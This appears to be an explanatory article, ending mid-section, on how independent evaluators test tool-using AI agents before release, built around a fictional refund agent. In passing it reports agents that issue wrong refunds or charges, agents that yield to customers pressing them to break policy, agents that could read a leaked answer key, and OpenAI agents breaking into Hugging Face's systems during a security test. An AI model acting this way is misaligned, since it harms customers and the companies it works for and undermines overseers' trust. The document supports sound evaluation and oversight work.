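# Independent pre-release evaluation of tool-using AI agents under production conditions

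## What is tested, and why training scores are not enough

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. It might read an order, change a booking or run code, then use the result to choose its next step. In an independent pre-release evaluation, someone other than the developer tests the agent before release, on tasks the developer has not seen and with the same tools, permissions and limits it will have in use.

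Developers also test their agents, and they usually have a score by the time of release. The score often comes from training, where a program marks each attempt and the model is adjusted to earn higher marks. How well that score predicts behaviour after release depends on what the program marked, which tasks it used, and which tools the tasks relied on.

### One run of a refund agent

A fictional online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that the kettle in order 1182 arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The software around the model combines her message with the shop's own instructions and descriptions of four tools to form the instruction. The tools are for reading an order, reading the returns rules, paying a refund, and handing the case to a member of staff.

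The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the order-reading tool and gives it the number 1182. The model cannot access the shop's database directly, so the surrounding software executes the call and adds the tool result to the conversation. The result lists a kettle at €40 and a set of mugs at €25, delivered six days ago. Based on this, the model chooses to look up the returns rules, which allow a refund for damaged goods within 30 days, and only for the damaged item. It then calls the refund tool with €40, receives a confirmation number, and writes a final answer telling the customer that €40 is on its way.

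The policy is the trained model that chooses each next action from what it has seen so far. The harness is everything around the policy (prompts, tool definitions, retry rules, limits, memory handling), and the agent is the policy together with its harness and tools. A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final answer or cut-off. The trajectory is the full record of a run: messages, the model's reasoning where available, tool calls, tool results and the final state of the shop's database.

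The vocabulary varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial", uses "scaffold" as another word for the agent's harness, and separates the record, or "transcript", from the final state, or "outcome". In its example, a flight-booking agent can end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

Real runs are often messier than the kettle's three tool calls. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, and end when the agent judges itself finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. Length matters because each action builds on earlier results. If each step of a five-step task had a 95% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole task would succeed only 77% of the time.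 The real pattern is less regular than this calculation suggests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, found that failures compound nonlinearly with task length and that success on sub-tasks does not reliably carry over to the whole task.

### What training rewards

A grader is the program, model or person that scores a run. In training, its score is the reward. Reinforcement learning lets the policy attempt a task many times, has the grader score each attempt, and then adjusts the model's parameters so that the actions in the better-scoring runs become more probable and those in the worse-scoring runs less so. In symbols, it raises

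J(θ) = E[r(τ)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, τ for a trajectory that the policy produces, r(τ) for the grader's score, and E for the average over trajectories. The customer and her €40 enter this formula only through r. If the grader rewards correct refunds, correct refunds become more common, and if it rewards something that merely tends to accompany them, that becomes more common instead.

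*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, shows how much can depend on r. Its tool-use stage begins with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments, which two filters reduce to about 2,000. One filter removes tasks that the policy always or never solves, because runs with identical scores provide no basis for reinforcing one over another. For each remaining task, the only training signal comes from a single verification function.

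Such tasks can now be generated automatically. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar et al., 2026) describes a pipeline at Apple in which a language model writes whole apps, including shopping apps that handle returns, and then writes tasks for each app. A task consists of an instruction, a starting database, a verifier that outputs yes or no, and a solver program that shows the task is feasible. The pipeline keeps a task only if the verifier outputs no on the untouched database and yes after the solver has run. The verifiers could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, but because of the cost, the Apple team instead gave a strong model up to four attempts per task, kept the first attempt that passed, and trained smaller models to imitate it. With either method, the verifier determines which behaviour the trained model learns.

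### Why a good score can mislead

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that most agents trained by reinforcement learning are evaluated on task distributions and interfaces similar to those used in training. Good results on such tests may not carry over to new environments. In preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), scores in the training domain rose as training went on while scores in unseen environments fell, so a developer who watched only the training domain would have missed the decline.

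Training does transfer to new tools, though. Szot and colleagues trained 849 models on different selections from 458,752 generated tasks and tested them on benchmarks with other tools. Their best data mix beat earlier large-scale training data by 30.5 percentage points on average, and as the data grew, adding more varied tools and databases helped more than adding tasks. But the generated instructions are unambiguous and never require the agent to ask the user a question. Shop customers write messages like "the thing I ordered is broken" when their order contained two things, and an agent's training score doesn't show whether it can handle such messages.

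Tools nearly always work in training, partly because training needs to be fast. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains agents for Atlassian's business software and computes the reward from the record of tool calls, which takes under a second and involves no live service. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, says that agent training commonly assumes stable, well-controlled environments, whereas real tools fail or return noisy and incomplete results.

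*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) expresses the performance gap as V(P₀) − V(Pₕ), where V(P₀) is a fixed policy's performance when every valid call returns the documented result, and V(Pₕ) is the same policy's performance when tools do not work as documented. Function-calling benchmarks largely measure V(P₀) alone. The gap can be wide. In the experiments in *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), much of what standard reinforcement learning had gained in clean settings disappeared under noise.

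Making tools fail at random during training does not help either. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tried this with a small model of 3 billion parameters. The model's test performance held up at training failure rates of up to 5% but dropped clearly at 10%. The LongCat developers, who adjusted the noise to the model's progress, report large gains under imperfect conditions without lower scores on standard benchmarks. Developers can therefore narrow the gap, but a score obtained with clean tools does not show whether they have.

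The grader can also pass a run in which the agent did not do the task. Suppose the shop's grader checks only that a refund for order 1182 exists and is no more than the customer paid. A run that refunds the full €65, including the mugs, passes. This is a high-reward failure, meaning a run that scores highly although the agent did not do the task, or did it by forbidden or harmful means.

It is easy to write a check that accepts a wrong refund. Anthropic's example of a refund task requires, among other things, an identity check, a processed refund and an amount of at most 100, so a €65 refund would pass the amount check too. (The example is a sketch of grader types, and a real test would presumably specify the exact amount.) The Apple pipeline's two conditions establish that a verifier accepts one correct solution and rejects doing nothing, but not that it rejects a wrong refund. The cases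 Kirgis and colleagues collected from agents' logs include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

Graders can also mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. The airline might have objected to that solution.

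### Fifteen agents, 24 months

Researchers at Princeton University checked whether two years of rising scores had brought much steadier agents, as they should have if a higher score were enough. Their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions, many of which require web browsing, and τ-bench is a customer-service simulation in which a second language model plays the customer. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, explains the method. The researchers ran each task five times, paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. They chose their twelve metrics before the experiments so that their hunch about slow progress could not influence the choice.

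The metrics fall under four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety:

- Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of one task end the same way, by similar actions and at similar cost.
- Robustness is how much of the agent's success survives failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, both on average and from task to task.
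- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how rarely the agent breaks constraints and how limited the harm is when it does.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, though there were small gains on τ-bench. Accuracy across the 15 agents ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. Overall reliability, an index with a maximum of 1 that excludes safety, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. Most agents handled outright tool failures well but differed widely in how they handled reworded instructions. The newest models violated constraints less often, but incorrect charges or refunds were still the most common violation.

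The claim that "reliability lags accuracy" compares a percentage with a composite index. The two share no unit, so the claim depends partly on how the researchers built the index, and they concede that their metrics involve some subjectivity. They also address the objection that sufficient accuracy would make reliability a non-issue. They say that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they do not see agents on course for it. A straight line through their early data would reach full reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, though this expectation may turn out wrong. The tracker has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or anything newer.

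The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that accuracy does not determine reliability. One agent in the tracker has an accuracy of 50.3% and a reliability of 0.80, while another is slightly more accurate, at 52.8%, but has a reliability of only 0.73. Accuracy scores also need checking. When the Princeton team audited its own harness, it found three leaks through which agents could access the GAIA answers, including a readable file that contained the answer key. The team closed the leaks, corrected an error in its consistency metric, added newer models, and found the same general trend.

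### What 800 passes leave open

In the shop example, an outside evaluator writes 200 held-out tasks, which nobody has used to train or tune the agent and its developer has not seen. The agent attempts each task five times, for a total of 1,000 runs, and the grader passes 800 of them.

That 80% fits very different agents. Princeton University's corrected formula for the outcome consistency of a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. It gives 1 when all runs end alike and 0 at an even split. Suppose the refund agent passes every task in four runs out of five. Its consistency is then 0.36 throughout, and any customer may be the unlucky one. Suppose instead that it passes 160 tasks in all five runs and 40 tasks in none. Its consistency is then a perfect 1, and the shop could send those 40 kinds of request to its staff, provided it can recognise them. (A measure called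 pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, also separates the two agents.)

Nor does the figure of 800 show how many customers received the right amount, or whether the agent owned up in the 200 runs that the grader failed. An evaluation that can answer such questions goes through these steps:

1. Settle who evaluates, and with what access to the agent.
2. Write the held-out tasks, choose the number of runs, and fix the release gate, the rule that determines which results allow a release.
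3. Replay recorded sessions: put the new agent into a recorded situation and see what it does from there.
4. Run whole tasks with production tooling, meaning the tools, permissions, limits and harness that the agent will have after release.
5. Make tools fail on purpose, with and without an error message.
6. Slow the tools down, and let the agent run out of tokens, tool calls, time or money.
7. Have people read runs that scored well, in search of high-reward failures.
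8. Apply the release gate.

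## The evaluator's independence and access

The refund agent passed 800 of its 1,000 runs. That count would deserve less trust if the developer had picked the 200 tasks, run them on its own servers and sent the evaluator the results, even if the report carried an outside firm's name. Calling an evaluation "independent" doesn't specify who controlled each part of it, so it helps to ask who pays the evaluator, who chooses the tasks and metrics, who runs the test, who holds the logs and who may publish. One can check each answer in contracts and records.

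Evaluators are often independent in some parts of an evaluation but not in others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows them running a model. Across the sample, evaluators who designed the tests without controlling the computers, data or model access were at most partly independent. This finding rests on the study team's own coding of a small sample, but the mechanism is clear, since whoever supplies the computers can also withdraw them.

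### Payment and criteria

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would also have to observe a cooling-off period when moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. Several authors work at organisations that would sell or carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal, but the rules would bind those organisations too.

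An evaluator that takes no payment from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it model access and free usage. An evaluator that will need access to a developer's next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. Adan and colleagues count this pressure as a threat to independence even when nobody censors anything.

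The refund agent is an easier case. The shop can hire the evaluator itself and make access a condition of buying the agent, so the developer has no say over the fee. The shop isn't neutral either, since it wants the agent to save it money, but it also loses €25 when the agent refunds €65 instead of €40.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics themselves, not just validate an approach the company has already chosen. The company gets a chance to correct factual errors but has no influence over the conclusions. In the shop's case, the developer could object that a task misstates the 30-day rule, but could not ask the evaluator to count a €65 refund as a pass because the customer was pleased.

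The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator needs enough time, enough compute for exploratory testing, control over scope, methods and the presentation of results, and at least open-ended query access, ideally with access to the model's internals. AEF-1 applies to a particular evaluation and assumes that the evaluator has already been allowed to conduct it.

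### Graders that share a model with the agent

An evaluator that meets all these conditions might still grade the 1,000 final answers with a language model from the same family as the agent's. If the agent's model produced a wrong answer that it judged correct, the grader may well judge it correct too.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor's AI shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest score is the audit's grade. An audit that runs the developer's own model on self-reported logs gets a 0, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

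Their argument about shared components comes from reliability engineering. Let the agent and an AI grader each miss a certain kind of fault with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Both miss it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 0.10, that comes to 1% when the misses are unrelated and 10% when they coincide perfectly, in which case the grader adds nothing. Adding graders helps less than one might hope, because n graders with pairwise correlation ρ are worth only

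n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In an earlier experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine language-model judges from seven model families carried about two independent votes, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. Those judges scored generated text and not audits, so the figure may not transfer. It does suggest that buying from another vendor reduces the correlation without removing it.

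Under this scheme, an audit by an internal team that uses a second agent from the same family and reads the provider's logs would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated this figure rather than measuring it. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, and that the team reports 60% of what it catches. Varying these assumptions moves the result between 2.0% and 15.7%, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

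Refunds are easy to check independently. A short program can compare the amount in the database with the amount in the task, and the incorrect €65 refund fails whichever model the agent uses. Human reviewers also share none of the agent's components, although they may struggle with the same hard cases. Some questions still require a model as grader, such as whether a final answer promises a refund that was never issued. For those, it makes sense to choose a model from a different vendor than the agent's and check a sample of its grades by hand.

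### Logs the developer could have changed

The evidence scale runs from the agent's own account to records that even the developer could not fake:

- At grade 0, the evaluator has only what the agent reports about itself, such as the final message that €40 is on its way.
- At grade 1, it has logs that the agent cannot edit but the developer or its hosting company can.
- At grade 2, each record carries a digital signature and an outside witness holds a fingerprint of the log, so any later change shows.
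- At grade 3, the records come from hardware that also proves which code produced them, so nobody could have invented them beforehand.

A shop can get most of the benefit without building the top level. If the evaluator runs the harness on its own machines and reads the final state directly from a test copy of the shop's database, the developer never handles the records.

An untampered log can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of public web addresses in which 74 readings ended at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the measuring tool's limit. Each record was authentic but contained only the first part of the content. A harness that cuts off long tool results produces the same defect in the long runs where agents are most likely to exhaust their budgets. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came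 from, and what someone left out and why. For the refund agent, the evaluator should be able to account for every run that started. If the developer restarted crashed runs and delivered 1,000 clean logs, the pass rate would be wrong even though no log had been altered.

### The access each test needs

Different tests call for different access, and a general promise of "deep access" may omit the one thing a test depends on.

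| Test | What the evaluator needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole held-out tasks | Release version of the policy, production harness, tool schemas (formal descriptions of each tool's inputs and outputs), a test database | The result describes a different agent |
| Replay | Recorded traffic, including the tool results | The evaluator has to invent the situations |
| Fault injection | A point between harness and tools where it can alter results | It sees only the failures that happen by chance |
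| Delays and budget exhaustion | Production timeouts, retry rules and limits | The agent may never reach a limit, or reach the wrong one |
| Human review | Full trajectories, reasoning traces where available, final database state | Reviewers see a polished answer and little else |

All of these also need compute. The basic test takes 1,000 runs, and repeating it with one tool fault in each task takes another 1,000.

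An evaluation can easily miss the release version. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported independent evaluations on early checkpoints (copies of a model saved before its training is complete) since GPT-4. Early testing leaves time for repairs, but the result is for that checkpoint. The refund agent can also change while its policy stays the same, if someone rewrites a prompt or raises the retry limit. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching explicit assumptions to every audit finding and withdrawing the finding once a key assumption no longer holds. The evaluator's report therefore has to name the versions of the policy, harness and tools, and the limits in force.

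Developers guard reasoning traces closely, partly because a rival could train on them, but some developers have shared them with an outside evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

### How much access is enough?

Giving an evaluator more access has drawbacks for the developer, so it matters how much the evaluator gains. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for three audit tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out each audit. They varied how deeply each probe could access the model, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had.

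In one task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Going from 4 to 100 queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large probes, while access to the model's internals cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, which are already visible.

In another task, the auditor had to detect when the developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Detection improved as the probe was given access to more of the model's internals.

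In the task closest to agents, Goyal and colleagues tested how well the probes detected lies in the replies of four open-weight language models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of lies from honest replies. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no access to the models' internals, 0.92 with only 100 replies and access to a single internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and that layer. Deeper layers added almost nothing on average. But the probes had learned one kind of lie, and on other kinds the probes with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data and more access sometimes made the drop worse.

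None of the audited models was an agent, and in two of the tasks they were tiny classifiers, so the lessons apply to the refund agent only by analogy. For testing outcomes, such as whether a customer received €40, more tasks and more runs should help more than access to the model's internals. The cheating task resembles a different concern, that the model answering the evaluator's calls is not the one the developer will release. Outputs alone may not show whether the two models are the same, and a signed record of the loaded version would be better evidence.

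### What developers promised in 2026, and what the law requires

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation limited its three researchers to six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to have embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

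Six employees of the outside evaluator METR have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, which now includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

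Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But it will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, and the two firms already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a rule that would disqualify Accenture.

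On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

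Critics compared these terms with the promise of employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. In the same report, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but concluded, correctly on the published terms, that it does not meet the September pledge.

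These projects run for a set number of weeks or follow one training run, so they are closer to periodic audits than to pre-release tests. That is partly deliberate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. The argument is sound for dangers inside an AI company. But any harm a refund agent does to customers happens after release, so the finished version is the right one to test for it.

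In the White House accord of 29 September, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards this pledge. The accord is voluntary, so a company could release a model without any outside test and face no legal penalty under it.

The law adds little for an agent like the shop's. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but according to Goyal and colleagues, it defines them so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would set audit requirements for frontier AI companies.

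The EU's AI Act requires a check before release only for systems it classes as high-risk, and in many cases the provider may do the check itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. A refund agent would probably fall into neither group. As adopted in 2024, the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, for instance to investigate a systemic risk, but it does not require such an evaluation before release. For now, a shop that wants an outside test before release has to write it into the contract.

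### Secrecy, privacy and delay

Developers fear that evaluators will publish trade secrets or carry them to a rival. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic answered that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. Precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both protect secrets, but staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator tied to one client loses some independence.

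Redaction is the usual compromise, but its value depends on whether readers can tell that something is missing. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes them, handle this fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, although it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm. The hardest disputes will remain, because the details a company most wants to hide can be the ones most relevant to the risk.

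User privacy is a stronger objection, and Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR. The shop's recorded sessions contain names, addresses and complaints. The evaluator could work with them on the shop's premises after someone has replaced the personal details consistently, so that order 1182 still matches the right kettle. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar approach to company secrets, letting only part of the audit team see them, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Public chat data can replace some private traffic but is less realistic.

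Delay also costs money, since the shop's staff handle the refunds by hand during each week of testing. To shorten the delay, the evaluator can write tasks and build the test database while the developer is still training the agent, then automate the runs on the release version. Reading the results is harder to speed up. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only two days on site at first, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones reports. If the release date left the shop's evaluator only two days to read 1,000 trajectories, the evaluator would face the same pressure to delegate.

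## Held-out tasks and the number of runs

The refund agent's evaluator needs 200 tasks, and the choice of tasks can greatly change the score. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 507 business tasks from five fields, with 20 runs per task and the same harness for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of its runs on retail tasks and 8% on car insurance. Claude Opus 5 beat the open-weight model Kimi-K3 by 66.5% to 57.4% across all five fields, but on retail tasks Opus 5 scored 80.7% and Kimi-K3 82.2%, a difference within the margin of error. A shop that used the overall score to choose a model would be basing its choice partly on how well the models handle insurance claims.

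### Drawing tasks from expected use

The best source of tasks is the shop's own past requests. The evaluator can take a year of them, draw at random, and turn each into a task: the customer's opening message, the relevant records in a test database, and the state the database should end up in. A random draw keeps dull and badly written requests in their true proportion, which is hard to do when inventing tasks at a desk. (A full year matters because a sample from the summer would miss the returns after Christmas.)

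Because real requests contain private data, Li and colleagues rebuilt confidential support cases with invented people and records. Each task has an opening request and a separate set of facts that the simulated customer reveals only when asked. The opening request can therefore be vague, in which case the agent should start by asking a question. The team does not claim that its 507 tasks represent business work in general. It also dropped cases with several defensible outcomes, which makes grading cleaner but removes some of the job's difficulty.

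A random draw will usually miss rare requests. If one request in 500 is an attempt to get someone else's refund, a sample of 200 tasks has about a two in three chance of containing no such attempt. The evaluator therefore has to add rare cases where a mistake would do serious harm. An ordinary benchmark score can also hide differences between agents. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their benchmark scores were roughly equal. Both models are old now, but agents still face customers who push for exceptions.

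Adding such cases changes what the total means. Suppose 150 of the shop's tasks are a random draw and 50 are rare and costly, and the agent passes 640 of 750 runs on the first group and 160 of 250 on the second. That makes 800 passes, or 80%. If the costly cases are only 2% of real requests, the estimate for real traffic is

0.98 × 85.3% + 0.02 × 64% = 84.9%.

The evaluator should report the two groups separately, because neither 80% nor 85% shows that the agent fails more than a third of its runs on the costly cases.

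### How far a task is held out

The evaluator can give the developer the tool schemas, the returns rules and a few practice tasks in the test's format, but keeps the real tasks and their expected outcomes private. If the developer hosts the policy, every task passes through the developer's servers during the test, so the contract should forbid training on that traffic. A task also stops being held out once the evaluator shows it to the developer to explain a failure. Testing the repaired agent then requires new tasks, and it takes less work to write some spare ones at the start.

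Published tasks cannot become secret again. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from public software projects, "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro as its successor. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis later dropped SWE-bench Pro too, after finding that some models had copied published fixes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends generating tests from adjustable templates instead of using a fixed list, partly because agents cannot look up answers to new tasks.

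But a new task can still closely resemble the training tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* distinguishes in-domain validation, which uses unseen tasks from a training environment, from tests in new environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, a model with 7 billion parameters trained in a simulated web shop and gained 58 points on test tasks from that shop. In four other environments, including a search task and a household simulation, it gained less than 5 points on average. Training on only the web shop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones by 60 points, so harder test tasks still benefited greatly from the training. Training in a grid world lowered the web-shop score from 29 to 10. These models were small and each trained in one environment, and broader training transfers better, but the test tasks in all of these comparisons could be described as "held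 out".

For the refund agent, one can picture the distance growing in steps:

- The developer's own template with a new order number and a new product.
- A new template from the same task generator.
- Real requests to this shop, with the tools the agent already knows.
- Requests to another shop, with other tools.

The agent will work in only one shop, so the evaluator needs to hold out only real customer requests. The developer may train on the shop's tools as much as it likes, since the agent will use them after release, but the requests have to be new. If the evaluator and the developer both used the same language model to invent customers, the 200 tasks might reflect the developer's assumptions about what customers write, even if nobody leaked anything.

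Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model using pass-or-fail verdicts from their own test environment, and its score on their benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. That put it slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.3%, though within the margin of error. The training may have taught the model general skill at business tasks or familiarity with this environment, and the benchmark score alone is not enough to determine which.

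### Faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues also examined all 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline and found faults in 25. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's written policy, such as by cancelling a ticket that did not qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the mean pass^5 (the chance of passing the same task in all five runs) of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

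The doubling needs careful interpretation because the team began its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises any average. The two means imply that the agents scored about 1.6% on the removed tasks, which could have been impossible or just very hard. The manual review suggests they were impossible, as does an earlier audit by Amazon researchers, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, and their disagreement on the other nine shows that careful reviewers can differ about what counts as a fault.

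Two language models that did the same job flagged 35 and 33 tasks. Each found at least 23 of the 25 that the human reviewers had identified, but between a quarter and a third of their flags were false alarms, so they suit a first pass better than a final verdict. They were also instructed to skip any run that the grader had passed, so this procedure can find good answers that the grader rejects but not bad answers that it accepts.

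OpenAI looked for both kinds of error when it audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. The benchmark asks agents to make changes to real software projects and checks their work with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests checked so little that incomplete work passed. The engineers assigned this last fault to 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI investigators assigned it to 4.1%.

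OpenAI conducted this audit of a test on which its own models compete, and the findings led it to withdraw its February recommendation. The estimate could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests or copied fixes could explain those passes, and either would be a reason to doubt the score.

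Faulty tasks also distort other measurements. Rabanser and colleagues found that nearly all agents looked more predictable on the 26 airline tasks that remained after the Amazon audit than on the full set. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Much of this can come to light before the agent runs at all. For each of their tasks, Li and colleagues checked that:

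- the task has its own identifier and belongs to the right field;
- no real personal data remains, and linked records agree with one another;
- the policy and the tools allow a definite solution;
- the environment starts properly and resets to the same state for another attempt;
- the grader rejects doing nothing, as well as wrong, missing or extra changes;
- full transcripts of trial runs show no ambiguity and no odd behaviour by the simulated customer.

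The shop could have a member of staff solve each task by hand, using the agent's four tools and without seeing the expected outcome. If their result differs from the expected outcome, someone has to find out which is wrong. The evaluator should also give the grader a €65 refund for the broken kettle and check that the grader marks it as a failure.

After the runs, it makes sense to recheck tasks the agent always failed, but failure alone does not prove that a task is faulty. The evaluator should remove a task only if it can identify a defect in the task itself, and should then remove all of that task's runs, including the passes. Otherwise, the removals will inflate the score.

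### Passing the same task several times

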